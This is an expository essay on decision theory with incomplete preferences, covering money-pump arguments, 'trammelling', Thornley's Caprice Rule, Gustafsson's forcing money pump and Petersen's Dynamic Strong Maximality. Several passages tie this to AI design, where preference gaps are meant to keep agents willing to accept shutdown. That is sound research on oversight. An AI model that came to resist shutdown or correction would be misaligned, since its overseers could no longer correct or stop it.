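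Wentworth and Lorell had noticed that John and David are short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign the contract. They call this "inconsistent myopia" and suggest that it makes sense when something else shapes the agent beforehand. A human designer could fill a short-sighted agent's gaps, as could evolution or stochastic gradient descent (the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments). Alternatively, John and David could also look ahead while trading, and value each pizza partly for what they might later get in exchange. Wentworth and Lorell expect most of the argument to still hold in that case.

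Thornley agrees that a far-sighted designer might benefit from filling a short-sighted agent's preference gaps. He denies that this supports the traditional coherence argument that advanced agents will themselves see that they must act like utility maximisers to avoid dominated plans. A designer who wants an agent with gaps, perhaps so that it accepts shutdown, can leave them open. Thornley is less sure about training, which might fill the gaps even if the designer doesn't want it to.

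Another commenter thought that outside pressure had always been part of the coherence argument. An agent with circular preferences might lose a little money on every trade and still be content, because each trade gives it something it prefers. It would face pressure to change only if something outside it, such as a training process, penalised the losses.

### Two money pumps

Thornley also doubts that a designer would always gain by filling the gaps. He imagines a short-sighted agent that will face one of two money pumps, each with probability 0.5. In both, it first chooses between A and B. In one, choosing B leads to an offer of A+, which the agent prefers to A, so an agent that chooses A misses a better option. In the other, choosing A leads to an offer of B+, which the agent prefers to B, so an agent that chooses B misses a better option.

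If the agent chooses A with probability *p*, its chance of a dominated result is

0.5*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5.

The designer can change *p*, the probability that the agent chooses A, by making the agent favour A or B, but the risk stays at 0.5. Thornley concludes that filling the gap lowers the risk only if one pump is more likely than the other. If the pumps' probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, the risk is 0.6*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.2*p*. The designer can reduce it to 0.4 by making the agent always choose B. To lower it further, the designer would have to make the agent far-sighted, and a far-sighted agent can avoid dominated results without filling its gaps.

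Even an agent with complete preferences should sometimes accept a higher risk of a dominated result. Suppose it must choose between A and A−. If it takes A−, there is a 60% chance that it will then be offered A+, and a 40% chance that it will be offered nothing more. Taking A− carries a 40% risk of a dominated result, compared with 60% for taking A. But if A− is far worse than A, and A+ is only slightly better than A, the agent should take A.

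These calculations weaken the idea that a designer should make the agent favour A or B. They don't rule out other commitments, because Thornley varies only the first choice. Suppose the pumps are equally likely, and the agent picks A or B at random and then refuses any further swap across a gap. It ends up with A or B half the time each. If the designer instead makes it swap B for A+ and A for B+, half of the A results become A+ and half of the B results become B+, so each of the four outcomes occurs a quarter of the time.

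The agent prefers this, although by Thornley's measure its risk of a dominated result is still 0.5. Its new dispositions also fit a utility function in which A+ and B+ tie at the top and A and B tie below them. So the example does not refute Wentworth and Lorell's central claim, at least for short-sighted agents that refuse some of the later swaps.

### When the contract fails

Wentworth and Lorell's argument also requires the committee members to agree, and they accept that bargaining could break down. John and David might disagree about which offers are likely, so that no pair of probabilities appeals to both. They might get around this with bets or insurance. Someone else could also earn a fee by arranging the deal, since both would gain from it. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that either markets already behave like a single utility maximiser or someone can make money by helping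 them do so.

A commenter on *Why Not Subagents?* was less confident. Contracts can be expensive to write, and the parties may not sign even a free one. The commenter cited a theorem by Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite about a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them. Under fairly general conditions, no voluntary arrangement can ensure every worthwhile sale without an outside subsidy, because each side has an incentive to misstate its value. A contract that made both sides reveal their values might solve the problem, but it would probably be expensive too.

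This is a serious difficulty for markets and other groups. It matters less for a single agent whose "members" are just the different utility functions that describe its preferences. The agent may have full information about all of those functions, and it can make a commitment without negotiating with anybody.

Single agents face other drawbacks too. In the numerical case, suppose making the swaps turns every B into B−, which is slightly worse. The agent must then compare a prospect of 10% A+, 40% A and 50% B with a second prospect of 40% A+, 10% A and 50% B−. The second gives it a better chance of A+ but replaces B with B−. If its gaps are wide enough that no improvement in A can make up for a loss in B, it need not prefer the second prospect.

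The commenter who supplied the numbers doubted that gaps are usually so wide. Suppose a person can't rank A and B, has an even chance of each, and is offered a billion dollars more with A in exchange for one dollar less with B. The commenter thought almost anyone would accept. That may be true of people, but Thornley wants AI agents to have wider gaps than people do. Also, when the agent can make the swaps without giving anything up, there is no loss to deter it from making them.

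### Not knowing which offers will come

Wentworth's main reply to Thornley is that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will get to make. When John and David must decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't yet know whether anybody will offer them pepperoni. Wentworth thinks small decision trees leave out this uncertainty, because they give almost every possible trade no chance of happening. He also notes that in Thornley's counterexamples the agent is indifferent to filling its gaps and never prefers to keep them. Petersen answers the worry about small trees by pointing out that his results in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* hold for trees of any size.

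Some trades have no chance of happening. One commenter gave the example that if John dies so that David can live, no later trade can bring John back. Wentworth accepted that his argument is weaker in such cases. The agent would neither gain nor lose anything by adding a preference that it will never act on.

Thornley extends his approach to uncertain offers. Suppose the agent can keep A or take B, and if it takes B there is a 50% chance of an offer of A+. The agent first predicts the probability *p* that it would accept that offer. Taking B now gives it a 0.5*p* chance of ending with A+ and otherwise leaves it with B. It then compares this gamble with A and chooses whichever it prefers. If it has a preference gap between them, it may choose either.

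The two weightings of meaning and money show that such a gap is possible. Accounting (A) scores 6 on the first weighting and 4 on the second. If *p* is 0.2, taking music gives a 10% chance of the better-paid accounting job (A+) and a 90% chance of music (B). This gamble scores about 4.3 on the first weighting and 5.8 on the second, so neither option is better on both.

Another commenter thought that keeping A must still be a mistake. If the agent takes B and accepts A+ whenever the offer comes, it ends up with either A+, which it prefers to A, or B, which it doesn't consider worse than A. Thornley replied that an agent with gaps can't always reason like this, because it would end up with circular preferences. Suppose there are also gaps between every version of A and every version of B, and a coin toss decides the outcome of each gamble:

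- The agent would prefer B to a gamble that gives B− on heads and A+ on tails, because B beats B− and isn't worse than A+.
- It would prefer that gamble to A, because B− isn't worse than A and A+ is better.
- It would prefer A to a gamble that gives A− on heads and B+ on tails.
- It would prefer that second gamble to B, which brings it back to where it started.

The commenter then found a better version of the objection, using Wentworth and Lorell's method of keeping B's share fixed. Suppose the agent tosses a fair coin at each choice. It ends up with A 50% of the time, A+ 12.5% and B 37.5%. If it instead takes B three-quarters of the time and always accepts A+, it ends up with A 25% of the time, A+ 37.5% and B 37.5%. Its chance of B is the same, but 25 percentage points have moved from A to A+. So even an agent that looks ahead can gain from a commitment if it would otherwise randomise separately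 at each step.

The commenter then concluded that an agent following the Caprice Rule wouldn't need this commitment, because it chooses a whole plan at the start and sticks to it. But the plan restricts the agent's later choices. If the agent sometimes keeps A and sometimes takes B, it has to accept A+ whenever it is offered, even though it has a preference gap between B and A+. Wentworth similarly objects that Petersen's DSM merely moves all the trammelling to the start.

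In his 2025 paper, Thornley uses this kind of planning to answer the argument that agents will fill their gaps. He holds that money pumps give an agent no reason to complete its preferences in advance if it can make a plan and carry it out. He thinks people designing AI agents need only know that resolute choice is possible, even though philosophers may disagree about whether it is always rational.

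## The view that resolute agents only act as if complete

Thornley agrees with much of what Soares, Wentworth and Lorell say about how agents with preference gaps will behave. He thinks such an agent must let its earlier choices restrict its later ones to avoid foreseeable losses, and that in a money pump this makes it act as if it had filled its gaps. But he denies that its preferences have to change, because a plan can settle choices that its preferences leave open.

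### Remembering what it turned down

The simplest agent of this kind appears in *There are no coherence theorems*. It follows a single backward-looking policy of never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down. In the souring tree, it may keep A or swap it for B. If it swaps, it has turned down A, so it can't then accept A−, and it keeps B.

Thornley argues that this policy never makes an agent change its preferences or act against them. Whenever the policy permits an option, it also permits everything the agent prefers to that option. Suppose the agent has turned down A+, the policy now permits it to take Z, and it prefers another available option, Y, to Z. The policy would forbid Y only if the agent preferred A+ to Y. But then, by transitivity, the agent would also prefer A+ to Z, and the policy would have forbidden Z too.

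The policy could still leave the agent with nothing to choose. Someone might give up the better-paid accounting job (A+) for music (B), then unexpectedly lose the music job and have to choose between accounting at the old salary (A) and accounting at a dollar less (A−). Both are worse than A+, so the policy forbids both. Thornley excludes such cases by assuming that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Someone who had foreseen the loss would have kept A+.

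In the sweetening tree, the policy alone doesn't stop the agent from keeping A and missing A+, because the agent hasn't turned anything down yet when it decides whether to swap A for B. Thornley's later Caprice Rule fixes this by comparing whole sequences of trades. It excludes a sequence if another available sequence leads to a result that scores at least as high on all of the agent's utility functions and higher on at least one. Accounting (A) scores 6 and 4 on the two weightings of meaning and money, and better-paid accounting (A+) scores 6.6 and 4.4, so the rule excludes keeping A. Music (B) scores 4 and 6, which neither accounting job beats on both weightings. The agent therefore has to accept the first swap, and it may then keep B or take A+.

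| Way of choosing | Possible results in the souring tree | Possible results in the sweetening tree |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | A, B or A− | A, B or A+ |
| Backward-looking policy alone | A or B | A, B or A+ |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A+ |

### Why looking ahead isn't enough

A sophisticated agent, which predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, might seem to need neither rule. It can follow a principle from *Money-Pump Arguments* called precautionary backward induction. An option is irrational under this principle if it might lead to something worse than a possible result of the alternative, while the alternative can't lead to anything worse than a possible result of that option. Only results that the agent could reach without further irrational choices count. In the souring tree, taking B might lead to A−, which is worse than A, and keeping A can't lead to anything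 worse than B or A−. So the agent keeps A and loses nothing.

Gustafsson then describes a tree in which this caution costs the agent money. The agent starts with A and receives up to four offers. A−− is slightly worse than A−, B− is slightly worse than B, and there is a gap between every version of A and every version of B.

| Offer | If the agent accepts | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First | It ends with A− | It gets the second offer |
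| Second | It ends with A−− | It gets the third offer |
| Third | It ends with B | It gets the fourth offer |
| Fourth | It ends with B− | It keeps A |

The agent reasons backwards from the last offer:

- At the fourth offer it has a gap between A and B−, so it might end up with either.
- At the third, accepting gives it B for certain. Refusing might give it B−, which is worse, and can't give it anything better than B. So it would accept.
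- The second offer is therefore a choice between A−− and B. There is a gap between them, so it might choose either.
- At the first, accepting gives it A−. Refusing might lead to A−−, which is worse, and can't lead to anything better than A−. So it accepts.

The agent ends up with A−, although it could have kept A by refusing four times. Gustafsson uses this forcing money pump to argue that rational preferences are complete. In it, the principle of precaution requires the agent to take the losing offer.

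A resolute agent avoids ending up with an option worse than another it could have had. Under the Caprice Rule, A rules out A− and A−−, and B rules out B−, so the agent plans to end with A or B. If it plans for A, it has to refuse all four offers. At the last one, it keeps A instead of taking B−, despite the preferential gap between them, because it has already turned down B.

The backward-looking policy gives the same result when the agent combines it with Gustafsson's principle. Since the agent can count on itself to refuse B−, refusing the third offer now leads to A, so it may accept or refuse that offer. Refusing either of the first two offers then leads to A or B. Neither is worse than A− or A−−, and A is better than both of those, so the agent refuses the first two offers. The combination also works in the sweetening tree, where accepting the first swap might lead to A+ and can't lead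 to anything worse than A.

In some decision trees, an agent that only looks ahead risks ending up with something worse than it could have had, whichever branch it takes first. In an example that Gustafsson takes from Peter Hammond, the agent chooses between a branch that offers A− or B and a branch that offers A or B−. In the first branch it might pick A−, which is worse than A, and in the second it might pick B−, which is worse than B. A resolute agent decides on A or B at the start and goes to the branch that offers it.

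Thornley concludes that agents with gaps must be resolute to avoid these losses. That is true only if "resolute" covers any agent whose lost options still limit what it may choose. Petersen also protects naive and sophisticated agents, but does so by adding DSM, which makes them keep ruling out plans that were worse than another plan at the start.

### A ranking for any one tree

In the souring tree, a resolute agent ends with A or B and never with A−. An observer could explain this by saying that the agent is indifferent between A and B and prefers both to A−. Thornley points out that such an explanation is always available. Call an option maximal if the agent prefers no other available option to it. An agent that avoids foreseeable losses in a tree must end with a maximal option, so its behaviour fits a ranking that ties all the maximal options and puts them above everything else.

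This ranking never contradicts the agent's preferences. By definition, the agent doesn't prefer any option to a maximal one, so the ranking can tie the maximal options at the top and put the others below them. The others can go in any order that respects the agent's preferences among them. In the tree with four offers, for example, A and B tie at the top, A− and B− could tie below them, and A−− could come last.

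Thornley calls this the "functional completing" of preferences. The agent acts in the tree as an agent with complete preferences would, though its preferences may still have gaps. The ranking also depends on the tree, since A and B are tied in the souring tree but B ranks above A in the sweetening tree.

An agent would have to settle every gap to become functionally complete across all its choices. Thornley's condition is that, for each pair of options with a gap, the agent has turned down something that it prefers to one of them but not the other. If it preferred that thing to both, the backward-looking policy would forbid both.

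Turning down A+ can settle the agent's gap between A and B, but it leaves the gap between A+ and B. Only turning down a still better option, such as A++ or B+, could settle that one. If the number of options is finite, the agent will reach a gap that nothing can settle, so turning options down never makes it functionally complete.

### Why a resolute agent sticks to its plan

Whether a resolute agent's preferences have changed depends on why it keeps to its plan, which philosophers have explained in different ways. Suppose, for example, that the professor who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A decides before meeting the dean to keep A and refuse every offer. Without this plan, the professor would prefer to accept when the dean offers C.

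*Money-Pump Arguments* cites McClennen's 1985 and 1990 work for the view that adopting a plan changes what the agent prefers. On that view, the professor who has resolved to keep A now prefers it to C and has no reason to accept the dean's offer. Gustafsson calls this the Revision Approach.

He cites the philosopher David Gauthier for a different view, on which an agent follows its plan even if it prefers not to. On this view, the professor still wants C but refuses it. Gauthier justified this in 1996 by arguing that the agent should compare following the plan with what it could have expected if it had never adopted one. Without a plan, the professor would have gone round the circle of contracts and paid the dean $60.

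McClennen's view is hard to classify. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen describes McClennen's resolute choice as carrying out a plan even when that means later choosing against a preference. This description is closer to the view Gustafsson finds in Gauthier. Gustafsson finds two more accounts in McClennen's later work. In the 1997 account, the agent has a second-order preference for being steadfast. In the 2009 account, the agent cares about both the outcome and how it reached it.

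These accounts all lead the agent to keep B at the second swap in the souring tree, but they disagree about its preferences:

| Account of resolute choice | Why the agent keeps B | Did adopting the plan change its ranking of A− and B? |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | It now prefers B to A− | Yes |
| Counter-preferential | It would follow the plan even against a preference | No |
| Conservative | It planned to keep B and doesn't prefer A− | No |
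| Constraint | It can no longer depart from the plan | No |
| Second-order | It wants to be steadfast | No |
| Fine-grained | It prefers B to "A− after giving up A" | No, but it has a preference about how it reaches A− |

If McClennen's early view is right, trammelling changes the agent's preferences, much as Soares, Wentworth and Lorell expect. The change could be small, because the agent has to prefer its plan only at the choices the plan covers and might still be unable to rank B and A− in an unrelated tree. On Gauthier's view, the agent's preferences don't change. On the fine-grained account, an agent that cares about keeping to its plans treats taking a job it once gave up, for a dollar less, as a different outcome from taking a job it never had at that same salary. It therefore prefers B to A− in the first case and has a preferential gap between them in the second.

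### Why gaps make resoluteness cheap

Thornley's agent has an easier task than the one Gauthier gives the professor. At the second swap, it has no preference between B and A−, so its plan can settle on keeping B without overriding any preference.

Gustafsson calls this the Conservative Approach and traces it to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. The agent follows its plan unless it prefers to depart from it. This approach wouldn't help the professor, who prefers C to A when the dean makes the offer. But Thornley considers agents that meet all the standard conditions for maximising expected utility except completeness. Their preferences are transitive, so they never face the professor's problem.

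He also distinguishes decision rules from tie-breakers. A decision rule narrows the agent's options to those it may choose, and a tie-breaker selects one if several are left. An agent with a gap between B and A− needs a tie-breaker. It could toss a coin, keep what it already has, or decide based on what it gave up. Taking into account that it gave up A departs no more from its preferences than tossing a coin would, and it prevents a loss.

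### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

Gustafsson rejects all of these accounts as answers to money-pump arguments. If an agent has to revise its preferences to avoid exploitation, he thinks this shows that its original preferences were irrational: "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments." He draws the same conclusion about gaps that an agent has to revise to avoid money pumps. In his view, an agent has a gap between two options if it would still fail to rank them after comparing them. Not having compared them yet isn't enough, because a preference is a disposition to rank the options if the agent were to compare them.

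He argues against Gauthier that an agent's preferences should already reflect everything it cares about, so choosing against them is irrational. The plan may be worth adopting because it is better than having no plan. But by the time the professor prefers C, the alternative to following the plan is getting C, so the bad result that the plan once prevented is no longer relevant. He thinks the fine-grained account fails similarly, because it is irrational to care about having stuck to a plan for its own sake.

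The Conservative Approach avoids the objection that the agent chooses against a preference. Gustafsson accepts that it would block his argument for completeness if rationality required agents to follow it, but he denies that rationality requires this. In the tree with four offers, an agent that followed the approach and planned to keep A would refuse B− at the end. Its only reason for not planning to take B− was that it could have had B instead. That reason no longer applies once B is unavailable, so Gustafsson sees nothing irrational in taking B−.

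When Thornley proposed the backward-looking policy, Gustafsson replied that it was the Conservative Approach, which he had already argued against. At the second swap in the souring tree, the agent can remember turning down A but can no longer have it. Gustafsson holds that the lost chance of A is then a sunk cost, like money already spent, and gives the agent no reason to refuse A−.

An agent that gives up A and ends with A− has still made a mistake, which Gustafsson places at the first swap. Someone who ended up in accounting for a dollar less would regret having left the original job. They wouldn't regret the second swap, because they don't prefer music to the job they now have. Gustafsson adds that the rationality of a choice can't depend on what the agent does later. So if giving up A is irrational when the agent later takes A−, it is also irrational when the agent later keeps B.

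This is hard to accept when the agent is certain it will keep B. A person who leaves accounting for music, knowing they will stay in music, gets a job they don't consider worse than the old one. They never choose against a preference, and they run no risk of ending up with the lower salary. Gustafsson acknowledges that his result may seem puzzling here. He suggests that people who are puzzled may be assuming it would be irrational for this person to break their own tie-breaking rule, but he rejects that assumption.

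### What agents will do

Thornley's main reply is that he and Gustafsson are asking different questions. Gustafsson asks what rationality requires. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley distinguishes this from the claim, common in discussions of AI safety, that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will have complete preferences. An agent could reliably follow the backward-looking policy even if rationality didn't require it to.

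Gustafsson thinks that neither keeping B nor taking A− would be irrational at the second swap. By his standard, then, an agent that always keeps B makes no mistake there. In the tree with four offers, an agent that sticks to its plan can end up with A, while one that follows his principle of precaution pays for what it could have kept. His argument may show that the agent's preferences were irrational to begin with, but it gives little reason to predict that a capable agent will pay.

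Gustafsson has two answers that bear on prediction as well as rationality. He doesn't see why the principle that only the future matters should be less plausible for artificial agents than for other agents. He also points out that avoiding money pumps can't by itself justify the policy, because an agent could avoid them just as well by having complete preferences.

The second answer limits what Thornley can conclude. If an agent can avoid loss either by filling the gaps in its preferences or by remembering what it turned down, we can't tell from the threat of loss which it will do. Thornley can say that the policy lets the agent keep its preferences, but he has also admitted that an agent may have little reason to mind losing its gaps. His argument still weakens the case for expecting completeness, since an agent can avoid these losses without being complete. Whether its gaps will last depends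 on how they arose and on what else affects its preferences.

### Would the agent pay for B?

One commenter asked Thornley how adopting a policy of always choosing B over A− differs from coming to prefer B to A−. The commenter argued that when we say someone prefers pizza without pineapple, we mean that they would pay to avoid pineapple in some range of situations, not that their brain performs some particular computation about pizza.

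On that understanding of preference, the two could still differ, because an agent might reliably choose B without being willing to pay for a better chance of it. Suppose an agent has given up accounting for music and now faces an even chance of keeping music (B) or going back to accounting at lower pay (A−). For a fee, it can raise its chance of music to 90%. If it really prefers B to A−, it should pay as long as the fee is low enough.

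The backward-looking policy doesn't require this. Suppose A− has a money score of 9 and A has 10. The even gamble then scores 4.7 on the first weighting and 4.8 on the second. The agent turned down accounting at full pay, which scored 6 and 4. The gamble isn't worse than that, so the policy permits it. With a fee of 0.1 on the money score, the better gamble scores about 4.1 and 5.7. The agent has a gap between the two gambles, so it may choose either.

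Thornley isn't sure whether a real agent that reliably chose B over A− would also spend resources to get B. If it wouldn't, he sees that as one more reason to think trammelling won't undermine his principles for keeping agents willing to shut down.

The question matters more because of Thornley's wider proposal. In people, several features of preference usually occur together: we reliably choose what we prefer, choose more or less arbitrarily when we have no preference, and spend at least a little to make preferred outcomes more likely. Thornley hopes the same will be true of artificial agents, so that training an agent to choose randomly between two options also makes it unwilling to pay for one over the other. By the same reasoning, an agent that learned to choose B over A− every time might also learn to pay for B.

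## The view that nothing is trammelled if the plan was open at the start

Sami Petersen and Eric Chen agree with Thornley that an agent can keep its preference gaps and still avoid foreseeable losses. They go further and argue that an agent that foresees its choices in the souring tree isn't trammelled at all, even though it predictably keeps B over A−. In their view, ending with A− was never open to it, because it could have had A. Their joint argument appears in one part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* and relies on Petersen's choice rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM).

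### The two clauses of DSM

DSM builds on Strong Maximality, a rule that Bradley (2015) designed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be intransitive as well as incomplete. The agent first eliminates every option that is worse than another available one. It then eliminates any option it considers equal to an eliminated one, and repeats this step until no such options remain.

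In Bradley's example, a teacher has only rough scores for three students. Ann is clearly better than Bob at maths and their English scores overlap, so the teacher ranks Ann above Bob. Bob and Carol each clearly beat the other in one subject, so the teacher ranks them equally. Ann's and Carol's scores overlap in both subjects, so the teacher doesn't rank them against each other. If the teacher has one prize to give, maximality permits giving it to Ann or Carol. Strong Maximality permits only Ann, because Carol ranks equally with Bob, who ranks below Ann. Bradley proves that the two rules agree when preferences are transitive, so ordinary maximality is enough for the souring and sweetening trees.

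To state DSM in symbols, let 0 be the start of the tree and n the point the agent has reached. M(n) is the set of strongly maximal plans among those still available at n. For a plan p from n onwards, let p₀ be the plan that leads from the start to n and then continues with p. DSM permits p at n if and only if

(a) p ∈ M(n), and

(b) there is no q ∈ M(n) such that q₀ ∈ M(0) and p₀ ∉ M(0).

Clause (a) requires the plan to be acceptable now. Clause (b) excludes it if it was unacceptable at the start and some other plan was acceptable then and still is.

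At the start of the souring tree, the plans that end with A and with B are acceptable, but the plan that ends with A− is not, because the agent prefers A. At the second swap, A is no longer available. Keeping B and taking A− both satisfy clause (a), since there is a gap between them. Clause (b) excludes A− because, of the two, only B was the end of a plan that was acceptable at the start.

Petersen words clause (b) in two ways. In his summary, it excludes a plan if another currently acceptable plan "strictly dominated" it earlier. In his formal section, it excludes a plan if such a plan was earlier "more choiceworthy". Keeping A dominated taking A−, but keeping A is no longer available, and keeping B never dominated taking A−. So the first wording, read literally, would let the agent take A−. The second rules this out, as intended, if "more choiceworthy" means that one plan was acceptable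 at the start and the other was not. Petersen's proof that DSM is consistent over time also needs this reading.

If preferences are transitive, clause (b) matters only when they have gaps. Bradley points out that adding an option can then make one of two acceptable options unacceptable while leaving the other acceptable. For example, adding A to {B, A−} makes A− unacceptable but leaves B acceptable.

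### Permissible, mandatory and chosen

Petersen and Chen's argument uses Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and those the agent makes. In Bradley's example, someone takes a banana when they could have had an apple. Their preferences must have permitted the banana, but may have permitted the apple too. Preferences can explain why the person didn't take some options, but something else, such as how the options were presented, may explain which of the others they took.

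At the first swap in the souring tree, the agent may either keep A or take B. If it takes B, we can then predict that it will end up with B, but Petersen and Chen think this prediction is harmless because it follows from a choice the agent was free to make differently.

On this view, the agent is like a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. The mule picks one arbitrarily and starts walking towards it. We can then tell which one it will reach, but this doesn't mean that it has lost any freedom.

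The mule's walk leaves out the second choice. To match the souring tree, the example would need a slightly smaller bucket of water beside the path to the hay. The mule prefers the full bucket to the smaller one but can't rank the hay against either. If it followed only its present preferences, it might stop at the smaller bucket. We can predict that it will reach the hay only if it also follows a rule like clause (b), which rules out the smaller bucket because the mule has already walked away from the full one.

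Petersen and Chen can reply that the smaller bucket was never an acceptable destination, because the full bucket ruled it out before the mule took a step. Likewise, the plan that ends with A− was unacceptable before the agent took B, and would have been just as unacceptable if the agent had kept A. So taking B rules out nothing that was open at the start, except A itself.

This describes DSM fairly, but the conclusion follows almost automatically from the choice of baseline. Petersen proves that, under DSM, a plan is acceptable later exactly when it was acceptable at the start. In a tree that the agent knows completely, its set of acceptable outcomes can therefore shrink only when outcomes become unreachable. An agent whose whole life was one such tree could never be trammelled in this sense, however predictable its later choices were. Petersen acknowledges that this part of his case is conceptual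 and that sceptical readers may not accept it.

Another difficulty is what "permissible" covers. Petersen calls clause (b) a partial tie-breaking rule and stresses that it never makes the agent choose against a preference. But if it only breaks ties, the agent's preferences still permit A− at the second swap, and the tie-breaker excludes it. Bradley's distinction is about what preferences permit, so it then gives no reason to call A− impermissible there. If the tie-breaker also helps determine what is permissible, A− is impermissible after this history and permissible without it.

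### When the agent doesn't see the second choice coming

Petersen does call the agent trammelled if the second swap comes as a surprise. The agent then faces two separate decisions, one between A and B and another between B and A−.

Under his extension of DSM to such cases, the agent keeps B. He counts it as a failure if the agent ends up with an option that isn't maximal in the enlarged tree when it could still have reached one that is. Taking A− would be a failure, because B is maximal and still available.

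Petersen doesn't blame the agent for losses it can no longer prevent. In the sweetening tree, for example, the agent might keep A because it doesn't know that B would lead to A+, and find out only once A+ is out of reach. He attributes this loss to ignorance, since an agent that was indifferent between A and B could have made the same mistake.

So the same moves in the same tree count as trammelling if the second swap surprises the agent, but not if the agent foresaw it. Suppose two people leave accounting for music, and only one knows that the old firm will later offer the accounting job back for a dollar less. When the offer comes, both follow Petersen's rule and refuse.

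The first person compared all three jobs at the start and ruled out the lower-paid one, whereas the second ruled it out only after hearing about it. If trammelling means that an option becomes impermissible partway through, only the second person was trammelled.

But both refuse the lower-paid job because they gave up the accounting job. If neither had ever had the accounting job, both could have accepted the offer. Foresight changes when they rule out the lower-paid job, but not why they rule it out or what they may do when the offer arrives. This supports a claim about timing, but not the claim that the past restricts one of them and leaves the other free.

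Partial foresight makes the distinction harder to defend. When chance decides whether the second choice arises, whether A− is ruled out at the start depends on how likely the agent thinks that choice is. Petersen says that A− is ruled out in this case too, because the agent prefers A to A−. But suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance of a lower-paid accounting offer after it takes music. On the two weightings of meaning and money, accounting (A) scores 6 and 4, music (B) scores 4 and 6, and accounting at lower pay (A−) scores 5.4 and 3.6 if its money score is 9. Planning to take music and accept the offer if it comes scores 4.7 and 4.8. Neither accounting nor staying in music beats this plan on both weightings, so the plan is acceptable at the start and DSM lets the agent carry it out.

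If *p* is the probability of the offer, the plan scores 4 + 1.4*p* on the first weighting and 6 − 2.4*p* on the second. Accounting always beats the plan on the first weighting, but matches or beats it on the second only if *p* is at least 5/6.

| What the agent expected when it took B | What DSM permits once A− is on offer | Does Petersen's account count it as trammelled? |
|---|---|---|
| A certain offer of A− | B | No |
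| A 50% chance of the offer | B or A− | No |
| No offer, because it never thought of one | B | Yes |

So an agent that thought the offer unlikely may accept it, while one that had never thought of it must refuse. The result for the 50% case changes if the agent can also toss a coin at the start to decide between A and B. That plan scores 5 on both weightings, which beats 4.7 and 4.8, so DSM would exclude accepting A−.

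### How much stays open

Petersen also has formal results for unforeseen choices. If a new branch contains no new options, the agent isn't trammelled. For example, an agent that took B over A and then discovers that it can go back may end up with either. If new options appear, at least as many options stay open as there are groups of mutually comparable options, however many choices the agent makes. Both results assume that chance plays no part. The second also assumes that preferences are transitive, and that an agent that can compare X with Y and Y with Z can also compare X with Z. Petersen expects these results to be especially useful for complicated real problems, where an agent may be wrong about what lies ahead. He adds that readers who reject his argument about foreseen choices can apply similar limits to those choices.

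The assumption about comparability excludes many ordinary gaps. A big enough raise would make accounting better than music on the first weighting and equal to it on the second. The agent can compare this better-paid accounting job with both music and ordinary accounting, but still can't compare music with ordinary accounting. The three jobs therefore don't divide into separate groups, and the guarantee doesn't apply. It does apply if no improvement can close the gap, which is the kind of gap Thornley wants AI agents to have.

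Even then, the guarantee covers only the best option in each group. If an agent gives up A+ for B and is later offered only A and A−, it must refuse both every time. Many of its actual choices could therefore be settled in advance without violating Petersen's limit.

### Does all the trammelling happen at time zero?

Wentworth objects that DSM moves all the trammelling to the start. As he understands the rule, the agent somehow picks one of its acceptable plans at time zero, then behaves as if it had complete preferences that fit that plan. Petersen and Chen deny that this is trammelling, because several plans were acceptable at the start. Wentworth takes their point to be that nobody knew in advance which plan the agent would pick.

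Wentworth thinks that whether the plan was open at the start is irrelevant to whether the agent is trammelled. If an agent's preferences gradually became complete, we would say it had lost its gaps even if nobody could have predicted which ranking it would end up with. In the same way, he thinks, a DSM agent may be going to imitate a complete ranking even if we don't know which one.

Petersen replies with the example of a single choice from {A, A+, B}. The agent may take A+ or B. If it takes B, we can't conclude that it prefers B to A+, because it might take A+ if we offered it the same three options again. Choosing a whole plan at time zero is the same kind of choice. The agent picks one acceptable plan, and the others remain as acceptable to it as before.

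This shows that picking a plan doesn't give the agent a complete ranking. But the reply depends on offering the same set again. Suppose the agent has given up A+ for B and then gets an offer it didn't foresee. If it is offered {A, A+, B} again, or just {A+, B}, DSM lets it take A+ or keep B. But if it is offered only {A, B}, it must keep B because it could have had A+, whereas without that history it could have chosen either.

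Wentworth's account is also too rigid, because DSM doesn't require the agent to settle on one plan at the start. In the sweetening tree, an agent that accepts the first swap may still choose either B or A+ at the second. The path it ends up taking will fit some complete ranking, but DSM didn't select that ranking at the start.

The dispute continued over whether such an agent would want to commit itself to anything further. Petersen asked Wentworth for an example of a commitment that the agent would strictly prefer to what it already does under DSM. Petersen argued that his results rule out any such commitment, since no other sequence of actions could predictably make the agent better off by its own standards. Another commenter replied that this was what worried the critics. On this view, the agent can't do better because it already makes the trades that a committee of subagents would agree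 to.

The earlier numerical example of swaps across a gap illustrates this. On the two weightings of meaning and money, refusing every swap scores 5.06 and 5.04. The best pair of acceptance rates, which gives the agent A+ half the time and B half the time, scores 5.3 and 5.2. If this second plan is available, DSM rules out the first. The agent therefore needs no contract, but it gives up its policy of never trading across a gap.

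Petersen denies that this is a bargain between subagents. His results guarantee that some options stay open, and an agent with X and Y open may always choose X, always choose Y, or switch between them. Two bargaining subagents, one favouring X and the other Y, would instead agree on how often to choose each option. This is a good reason to distinguish DSM from a contract that fixes the whole ranking, but it doesn't address the narrower worry that the agent will trade across a gap whenever this brings a gain.

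### Is DSM resolute choice under another name?

Petersen says that DSM works for naive and sophisticated choosers as well as resolute ones, although it can seem like resolute choice under another name because clause (b) looks back to the start. He gives separate proofs for naive and sophisticated choosers. He omits a formal proof for resolute agents because they carry out a plan that was acceptable when they adopted it.

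A naive agent that uses DSM can reconsider its plans at every point without reaching an outcome that was unacceptable at the start. Petersen proves this for decision trees without chance, and for trees with chance if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards.

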